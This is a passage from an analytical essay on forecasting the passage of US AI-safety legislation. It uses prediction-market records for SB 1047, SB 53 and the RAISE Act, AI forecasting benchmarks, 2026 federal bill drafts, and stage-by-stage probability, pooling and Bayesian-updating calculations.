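Other studies are more favorable to the markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that in the 2024 presidential race, every forecast based on market prices beat every model based on polls. Markets on individual House districts did worse because few people traded them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms, in which probabilities matched outcomes well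 overall but had systematic errors in some of the most consequential fields.

A bill contract is more like the neglected House districts than the presidential race. Le's results also vary a lot within politics. For contracts on the Electoral College, b ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 depending on the time left, but for contracts on the Trump administration it went as low as 0.54, so prices were sometimes too extreme. Moving a bill contract's price further from 50% therefore may not improve the forecast.

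A proper test would take every bill contract on a platform, record its price 90 days before the deadline, and compare the prices' Brier score with the score from using the past enactment rate for bills at the same stage as the forecast. Polymarket lists enough bills to start such a test, but many of the contracts had drawn less than $200 as of mid-May 2026.

### The price record for AI bills

Saved copies of Manifold's pages show prices for three measures whose outcomes are now known. The California question resolved yes because of SB 53, and the New York scores are based on the assumption that Hochul's signing of the RAISE Act in December 2025 counted.

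| Question | Date of the price | Days before the outcome | Chance of a law | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | About 20 September 2024 | 9 | 26% | Veto | 0.07 |
| California law in 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 241 | 51% | Law | 0.24 |
| California law in 2025 | 8 June 2025 | 113 | 47% | Law | 0.28 |
| California law in 2025 | By September 2025 | A few weeks | 52% | Law | 0.23 |
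| New York law in 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 322 | 25% | Law | 0.56 |
| New York law in 2025 | 8 June 2025 | 194 | 24% | Law | 0.58 |
| New York law in 2025 | By September 2025 | About 100 | 63% | Law | 0.14 |

SB 1047 has the fullest forecasting record. Polymarket's contract drew $554,000 from 519 traders. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) opened on 6 August, drew 118 forecasters and closed at 1%. Newsom had already vetoed the bill by the time the question closed, so the 1% is not evidence of forecasting skill.

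Metaculus' scoring gives a better idea of what its users thought earlier. The site's baseline score is the average of 100 × (1 + log₂ p) over the life of the question, where p is the probability given to what happened. The pooled forecast scored 19.9, the same as a constant 57% on "no". Users were therefore close to undecided for much of those eight weeks.

By about 20 September, traders were leaning strongly toward a veto. Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 17% chance of a signature, 77% of a veto and 6% of the bill becoming law without a signature. The first and last add up to a 23% chance of the bill becoming law, but Manifold's main market on that outcome was at 26%. Another Manifold market copied the Metaculus question, which required a signature, so it should have matched the 17%, but it was at 23%. These gaps of three and six points between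 prices for the same event are a fair measure of the noise in play-money prices.

Even so, the traders' forecast for this bill was far better than one based on the base rate. A forecaster who used only Newsom's 18% veto rate for late-session bills would have given SB 1047 an 82% chance of being signed and scored 0.67.

The 2025 California question was much less useful. It stayed within a few points of 50% from January until at least late summer, with 10 to 13 traders, while SB 53 moved through the legislature. The New York price was badly wrong on 8 June, days before legislators passed the RAISE Act, and then rose to 63%. Traders apparently expected the question to require a signature, since the price would have been close to 100% if passage alone were enough.

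The table has no market price for the 2025 moratorium, though one from the final week would have been especially interesting. The reconstructed whip count's estimate of 63% a day before the vote would have scored 0.14, but the reconstruction was made with hindsight.

### Federal contracts in 2026

| Contract | Date of the price | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold: federal preemption by 3 January 2027 | Before 19 November 2025 | 38% |
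| The same | March 2026 | 24% |
| Kalshi: AI regulation becomes law in 2026 | Mid-March 2026 | 32% |
| The same | Early June 2026 | 17% |
| Polymarket: AI safety bill before 2027 | 11 May 2026 | 30% |
| The same | Mid-May 2026 | 28% |

The preemption prices come from two copies of the Manifold question *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* The first has six traders and the second has 13. The question resolves yes even if a law overrides only some state AI rules, or only penalizes states for passing them, so it covers much more than the moratorium.

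Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* gives Kalshi's March price, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* gives the June price. Much of the 15-point fall between them may simply reflect there being less time left to pass a law. If the chance of a law were spread evenly over the remaining months, a contract at 32% in mid-March would fall to about 25% by early June without any news. But Congress often leaves must-pass bills until December, so the passage of time may explain less of the fall, and bad news for AI regulation more.

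The 28% and 30% figures also cover more than AI safety bills in the narrow sense. The rules of Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* cover any federal law that restricts how AI systems can be trained or stops their use in certain applications, so a law on children's chatbots might qualify. The contract covers all such bills together. If each of the 37 restrictive bills on Steptoe's tracker independently had a 1% chance of becoming law, there would be a 31% chance that at least one did. A price near 30% is therefore compatible with each bill being very unlikely to pass.

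It can be unclear which laws count as an "AI safety bill." The Take It Down Act, which restricts one harmful use of AI image tools, became law in May 2025, but Orrery's contract *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* resolved no. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* avoided this ambiguity by specifying in advance that the act did not directly regulate AI systems. RAND's pooled forecast ended at 1%, and no qualifying law passed.

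### Why three outcomes prove so little

The seven resolved prices in the table cover only three outcomes. Taking the last price for each measure gives an average Brier score of 0.14, much better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. If Hochul had vetoed the RAISE Act, the average would have been 0.23, only slightly better than always forecasting 50%.

Checking a platform's calibration takes many cases. If the platform gives each bill in a group a 20% chance of passing, a researcher needs around 60 such bills to measure their actual pass rate to within about ten percentage points. Only four frontier-safety bills have reached governors' desks.

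The bills also influenced one another, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of bills. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, five bills provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. A trader who correctly guessed in 2025 that governors would accept milder rules would have been right about both California and New York, but those two correct forecasts should count as one insight.

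### Does a price add anything to the news?

A prediction market's price helps someone who already follows the news only if traders know something she doesn't or weigh the same facts better. The forum discussion of SB 1047 suggests that traders mostly used public facts, such as Newsom's veto rate and the Assembly vote. Newsom had also publicly expressed doubts about the bill by the time Manifold's traders put the chance of a veto at 77%. A reader who knew these facts could have reached a similar figure without a market.

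New York's price also rose after a public vote rather than before it. California's flat price suggests that a market with a dozen traders may not even keep up with the news. Finance professor Eben Lazarus told KQED that people should often ignore these markets' daily movements because small trades and minor news move them so much.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives* tests whether a price leaves out information by imagining a trader who believes a rival forecast and buys one contract a day on whichever side that forecast favors. If she makes a profit over many contests, the rival forecast contained information that the price lacked. On control of the House in 2024, a trader who believed FiveThirtyEight's model would have earned 32 cents per dollar against Kalshi, even though the market was busy. That was a single event, so luck could explain the profit.

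A forecaster can test their judgment of a bill against the market by writing down a probability based on the vote count before looking at the price, then checking later whether trading on the difference would have made money. Dean Ball gave SB 53 a 75% chance of passing. Trading on that forecast at a price of about 50 cents would have made about 50 cents per contract, since each contract paid $1. One such success is only an anecdote, but 50 would be good evidence that an expert who reads the bills can forecast better than the market.

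Market prices are most likely to add information when a bill is awaiting the governor's or president's signature, because there is no vote to count and a few staff members know which way the decision is going. They probably add the least for a newly introduced bill with a distant deadline and no traders.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. On 20 August, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI systems finished first and second in September (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). A year earlier, a bot run by Metaculus had come 37th out of 551 (*AI forecasting in 2026*).

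Metaculus also compares bots with professional forecasters on identical questions. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the score of the bot team against the professionals, where zero means a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
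| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. The bot team's score depends heavily on which bots it includes. The team in the table had the ten best, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

In July 2026 the organizers of another benchmark, ForecastBench, announced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI models had probably caught up with elite human forecasters. But half of the benchmark's questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Manifold, and the models see the platform's own forecast before they answer, according to *The copier line*. A model can do well on those questions by copying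 that forecast. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that such a model's forecast moves whenever the market moves, even when the market overreacts. Someone who consults both a market and an AI system that has seen the market's price may therefore not be getting two independent forecasts.

None of these headline results is about legislation. Typical questions in Metaculus' spring series were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. A bot that does well on those questions may still fail to predict that a committee chair won't hold a hearing on a bill.

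But AI systems have one advantage over markets and professionals: they can forecast a very large number of bills at low cost. If state legislators introduce another 1,500 AI bills in 2027, a researcher could have an AI system forecast each one in its first week and record the answers. At a passage rate of 7% to 12%, between 105 and 180 would become law, enough to measure the system's calibration and compare it with the base rate. Recording the forecasts in advance would also rule out leakage. Only a few of the bills would be about frontier safety, but a system that couldn't predict the rest would be a poor guide to those few.

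## Combining the evidence into one forecast

A forecaster can't rely on any single tool to estimate whether a federal law will put safety duties on frontier AI developers by the end of the Congress that begins in January 2027. The bill that might do this probably doesn't exist yet, so there are no votes to count, and market prices are less reliable because the deadline is two years away. The forecaster has to combine several inputs, most of which are judgments.

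### Federal legislation in December 2026

Members of Congress worked on four versions of a frontier-safety law in 2026, and none has become law:

| Version | Main duties for developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| House discussion draft, June | Rules for frontier models within a much broader bill | Overrides them for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | Overrides less than the June draft |
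| Senate draft, September | A duty of care, and a government power to block releases | Overrides them |
| Trahan's outline, November | A revision of the FRONTIER Act | Leaves stricter ones in force |

The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the three-year limit, but people disagreed about what the clause covered. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would not have preempted Illinois's SB 315. Sacha Haworth of the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project told the same outlet that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Within a week, a leading House Democrat had undercut the plan, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*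 (2026) described a party split between compromise and sweeping regulation.

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and, as of September, no action beyond referral to two committees. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements vary with the developer's size. Nat Purser of the auditing group AVERI praised its narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a September markup and new language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

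The Senate talks involved more powerful people. Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under their proposal, the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge that in court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary might also gain the power to demand proof of reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The talks stalled before the election. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

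The two parties' negotiators seem closer to agreement on safety duties than on preempting state laws. Many groups that want strict duties also oppose broad preemption. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied organizations asked for binding standards, independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. A bill that overrides state laws could therefore lose the support of some of the people who most want a safety law.

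Democrats then won both chambers. *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that their plans include bills on product liability and on energy prices near data centers. Bills on these subjects need not impose a safety duty. *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that two House Democrats and a Republican are starting a caucus on AI safety. It also cites a poll in which 91% of Americans favored "safety guardrails", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any bill. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, calls a federal standard possible but predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue.

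The annual defense bill offers another route, though its record on AI preemption is poor. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) covered an attempt in November 2025. Republicans then dropped the idea from that year's bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

### The resolution rule

The question resolves yes if a federal statute requires private developers of frontier models to test for, reduce or report catastrophic risks, and lets the government or a court penalize those who don't. The window opens in December 2026. Congress must pass the bill before noon on 3 January 2029, when the next Congress ends. A signature up to 15 January counts, because the president has ten days to decide.

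A frontier model is a general-purpose model above some threshold of computing power, spending or capability. The rule shouldn't give a number for that threshold, because proposals define it differently. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, uses 10^26 operations, but the Senate negotiators were discussing the most advanced capabilities instead. The rule also shouldn't depend on the bill number.

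| If this becomes law | Result |
|---|---|
| A duty of care that the commerce secretary can enforce | Yes |
| A weak reporting duty that overrides every state AI law | Yes |
| An order to an agency to issue binding safety rules by a fixed date | Yes |
| Permission for an agency to issue such rules if it wants to | No |
| A voluntary testing program | No |
| A general product liability law for AI | No |
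| Chip export limits in a defense bill | No |
| Age checks for chatbots | No |

A law like the one in the second row could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now in California, New York and Illinois. The question would still resolve yes, so forecasting whether AI will be safer requires a different question.

Disputes are most likely over the agency rows. Congress often leaves details to an agency, and a statute can order an agency to act but include so many exceptions that the order works like permission. Whoever writes the question should name a person or panel to settle such cases.

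### A starting point of 15%

The 2% to 4% enactment rates for individual federal bills are too low for this forecast, since any one of many bills could resolve the question yes. Ten serious proposals with a 2% chance each would give an 18% chance of at least one law if they were independent. Most would be rival versions of the same thing, so they aren't independent, and this method gives a figure below 18%.

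Another method counts Congresses instead of bills. AI safety was under discussion in the 2023–24 Congress and in the current one, and neither has passed a qualifying law. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n tries. With no successes in two tries, the estimate is 1/4, or 25%, but two cases are so few that this result depends mostly on the formula rather than the data.

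A starting point of 15% falls between these figures and is a matter of judgment. It doesn't account for the midterms, the Senate talks or anything else specific to the next Congress.

### Two routes to a law

The probabilities in the next table are judgments, not measured frequencies. Each is the chance that a bill clears a stage, given that it has cleared the earlier ones. The last column shows how many percentage points the final forecast changes when that probability moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their best guesses.

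| Route | Stage | Low | Best guess | High | Change in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own bill | House floor vote | 55% | 70% | 85% | 5 |
| Own bill | House passage | 90% | 95% | 98% | 1 |
| Own bill | 60 votes in the Senate | 25% | 40% | 55% | 9 |
| Own bill | Both chambers agree on a text | 60% | 75% | 85% | 4 |
| Own bill | Signature | 65% | 80% | 90% | 4 |
| Must-pass bill | One chamber adds the duties | 25% | 40% | 55% | 7 |
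| Must-pass bill | The duties survive negotiations | 20% | 35% | 50% | 8 |
| Must-pass bill | Signature | 90% | 95% | 97% | 1 |

For a standalone bill, multiplying the best guesses gives 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 16%. For a must-pass bill, it gives 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.95, or 13%.

The new majority's interest in AI makes a House vote likely, but the split among Democrats and competition from their other AI bills keep the estimate at 70%. In the Senate, 56 Democrats need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, or five if someone like Bernie Sanders, who wants a pause in advanced AI, votes no because the bill is too weak. Finding four Republicans is plausible, since Thune and Cruz were willing to discuss a duty of care. But the draft they were discussing overrode state laws, and a Democratic Senate may not offer that. The 40% includes a small chance that Democrats abolish the 60-vote rule.

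The estimated chance of a signature is 80%, slightly higher than the 74% worked out earlier for the two versions of the FRONTIER Act, because a bill with 60 Senate votes would usually have some White House support.

The chance of adding the duties to a must-pass bill is put as high as 40% because two years bring two defense bills and several spending bills. If the duties are added, the chance that they survive is put at only 35%. Preemption failed in both the 2025 budget bill and the 2025 defense bill, although those attempts offered little in exchange, and safety duties might have more support. A bill can also stall after one chamber approves it. According to Steptoe's tracker, the Senate passed a bill in January 2026 that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and it had gone no further by August.

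Adding 16% and 13% would give 29%, which is too high because some of the same circumstances would make both routes work. The main one is probably a deal between the parties on preemption. Suppose such a deal has a 40% chance, again a judgment:

| | With a deal | Without a deal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal or no deal | 40% | 60% | |
| Own bill would succeed | 35% | 3% | 16% |
| Must-pass route would succeed | 28% | 3% | 13% |
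| At least one would succeed | 53% | 6% | 25% |

The two routes overlap by about four percentage points, which is the chance that each would have worked if the other had been closed. If they were independent, the overlap would be only two points. A 1% chance of passage in the last weeks of the current Congress adds less than a point, so the forecast stays at about 25%.

With the chance of a deal held at 40%, the forecast ranges from about 9% with every input at its low value to about 43% with every input at its high value. The eight inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the chance of a deal is also uncertain, so 15% to 40% is a sensible range.

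The forecast is more sensitive to the chance of getting 60 votes in the Senate than to any other single stage. It is even more sensitive to the chance of a preemption deal, because a deal affects several stages at once. Lowering the chance of a deal to 20% cuts the forecast to 15%, and raising it to 60% lifts the forecast to 34%. An hour spent finding out what Cantwell and Cruz would each accept on state laws would probably improve the forecast more than a week spent refining ideal points.

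### Pooling with a market price

No contract described so far matches this question. Polymarket's AI safety contract covers more kinds of law and ends at the close of 2026. But suppose a market opens on the exact rule above and implies a 40% chance after corrections for fees and the distant deadline.

The usual way to combine two probabilities is to average their log odds, the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no:

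ln(p/(1 − p)) = w × ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + (1 − w) × ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))

A forecaster can combine their own estimate with a prediction market's by taking a weighted average of the log odds. If the forecaster's estimate is 25% and the market's is 40%, the log odds are −1.10 and −0.41. Equal weights give an average of −0.75, which converts to 32%. If the market has few traders and gets a quarter of the weight, the result is 28%.

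A plain average of 25% and 40% is 32.5%, and averaging their log odds gives 32%, so the choice of method barely matters here. It matters more for small probabilities. If the market were at 1%, a plain average with 25% would give 13%, while averaging log odds would give 5.5%. The log-odds result is closer to the market's 1% because the method compares odds by their ratio. That is sensible if traders have good reason to be so confident, but a mistake if the 1% comes from a contract nobody trades.

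Averaging assumes that the two forecasts rest largely on the same evidence. If they don't, the right combination could be higher than either. Suppose both began at 15%, and the forecaster moved to 25% after reading the bills while traders moved to 40% because of private conversations with senators. If their evidence were completely separate, we should add both shifts in log odds to the starting point, which gives 56%. But traders and forecasters read the same stories about the midterms, so a forecast near the average, 32%, is much easier to defend.

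The same problem arises with a third source. If an AI system also gives 40%, an equal average of all three forecasts is 35%. But if the system saw the market price first, its agreement adds almost no information, and the two together should get the weight of one forecast, which brings the answer back to 32%. Even without copying, three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide only about as much information as 1.15 independent ones.

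### Updating on a committee vote

Anyone following the news in September 2026 could easily have changed their forecast too much. On the 10th, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the next week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported Cantwell's objections. By the 16th, the chance to act before the midterms had nearly gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On the 29th, Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

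The first story was only about introducing a bill, so it should have raised a forecast very little.

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. The forecaster asks how likely the event would be if a law were on its way, and how likely if it weren't, then multiplies the current odds by the ratio of the two. Suppose the House Energy and Commerce Committee may vote on a successor to the FRONTIER Act by August 2027. These chances are invented:

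| What the committee does by August 2027 | Chance if a law is coming | Chance if no law is coming | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the bill with several votes from each party | 60% | 25% | 44% |
| Approves it on a party-line vote | 20% | 35% | 16% |
| Holds no vote | 20% | 40% | 14% |

A 25% forecast is odds of 1 to 3. The bipartisan vote multiplies the odds by 60/25, or 2.4, which makes them 0.8 to 1, or 44%. A party-line vote lowers the forecast even though the bill has cleared a stage, because it suggests that four Republican senators will be hard to find. (For a bill in a state legislature under one party's control, the same vote would be good news.)

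A forecaster can check such a table by averaging the three new forecasts, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The average must equal the current forecast of 25%. If it were 35%, the forecaster would already expect to raise the forecast, and should raise it now.

### Updating on a presidential statement

Now suppose the committee has approved the bill with votes from both parties, and the forecast is 44%. In October 2027 the White House announces that the president would veto any AI bill that leaves stricter state laws in force. The forecaster puts the chance of such a statement at 20% if a law is coming and 40% if it isn't, so the odds halve from 0.8 to 0.4 and the forecast falls to 29%.

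Both chances must account for the committee vote. A bill that has just cleared committee without preemption is the kind most likely to provoke a veto threat, so the threat is less surprising, and less informative, than it would have been in January. The statement is also a bargaining position, because it includes a condition for signing the bill, and a president who wanted no law at all would have little reason to offer one. If Democratic leaders replied by offering a two-year preemption clause, the forecast could end up above 44%.

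A forecaster can either apply the Bayesian update to the total or lower the 80% estimate for a signature and multiply the stages again. Both methods are reasonable, but doing both counts the statement twice.

### The tools on four settled cases

The next table shows what forecasters could have learned from each tool about SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the 2025 moratorium. Percentages are chances of becoming law unless otherwise noted.

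| Tool | SB 1047: vetoed | SB 53: signed | RAISE Act: signed with a rewrite | Moratorium: removed 99–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for state AI bills, previous year | 7% | 16% | 16% | Nothing, since it was part of another bill |
| Models of which bills reach a vote | Chance of a floor vote, nothing on the veto | Chance of a floor vote | Chance of a floor vote, nothing on the rewrite | Nothing, since leaders had to bring up the budget bill |
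| Party and ideal points | Passage by Democrats, nothing on the veto | Passage by Democrats | Passage by Democrats, nothing on the rewrite | A party-line vote to keep it, which was wrong |
| Text and language models | No test | No test | No test | No test, and most studies leave out amendments |
| Sponsors | Little | Little | Little | A strong sign once Blackburn and Collins sponsored its removal |
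| Whip count | Nothing after passage | Nothing after passage | Nothing after passage | Chance of removal: 63% a day before, 99% an hour before |
| Executive's record and signals | Chance of a veto: 15% to 50% | Chance of a veto: 5% to 16% | Chance of a veto 16%, of a rewrite 10% | Nothing, since Trump had taken no specific position |
| Prediction market | 26% nine days before | About 50% for months | 24% before passage, 63% after | No price on record |

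Several cells show more favorable results than a real test would. The whip count was reconstructed with hindsight, and the RAISE Act percentages come from Hochul's record for all of 2025, which nobody had when the bill passed in June.

The base rate looks bad here because the four cases are famous bills, three of which reached a governor. It gave two bills that became law only a 16% chance each. A fair test would include the many state AI bills that died in committee, and on those a low base rate would have beaten nearly every other method.

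The executive's record and signals were useful for all three state bills because the legislature had already acted and only the governor's decision remained. They were almost no help with the federal moratorium, where the whip count was the only tool that could track the outcome from day to day. The most useful tool depends on the next obstacle. For the federal forecast, that obstacle is still getting a bill with a preemption compromise onto the floor, so in early 2027 committee assignments, draft texts and the sponsors' public demands should carry the most weight. A whip count becomes worth doing once the Senate has a text.

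### Errors that would ruin the forecast

The sizes in this table use the best guesses above.

| Error | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Treating the midterms as decisive | Too high. If 60 Senate votes and a signature were certain, a bill's chance of passing on its own would be 50% instead of 16% |
| Counting chatbot, chip or liability laws | Too high, by an unknown but probably large amount |
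| Adding the two routes together | Too high, 29% instead of 25% |
| Leaving out must-pass bills | Too low, 16% instead of 25% |
| Following H.R. 9925 by number | Too low, because that number expires in January 2027 |
| Using chances for bills in general at the later stages | Too low, because the bills that get that far are stronger than average |
| Counting the same news several times | Too far in whatever direction the news points |
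| Assuming senators decide independently | Too high if the expected count is above 60 votes, too low if it is below |

The most tempting error is to leave the forecast unchanged as time runs out, which makes it too high. If the 25% is spread evenly over the two years of the next Congress, a forecaster who reaches July 2028 without a law or any other news should be down to about 8%. If half of the chance falls in the last six months, when Congress passes a defense bill and clears unfinished business, the figure is 14%. Only a bill on the floor calendar, or text in a must-pass bill, would justify a forecast still at 25% that summer.
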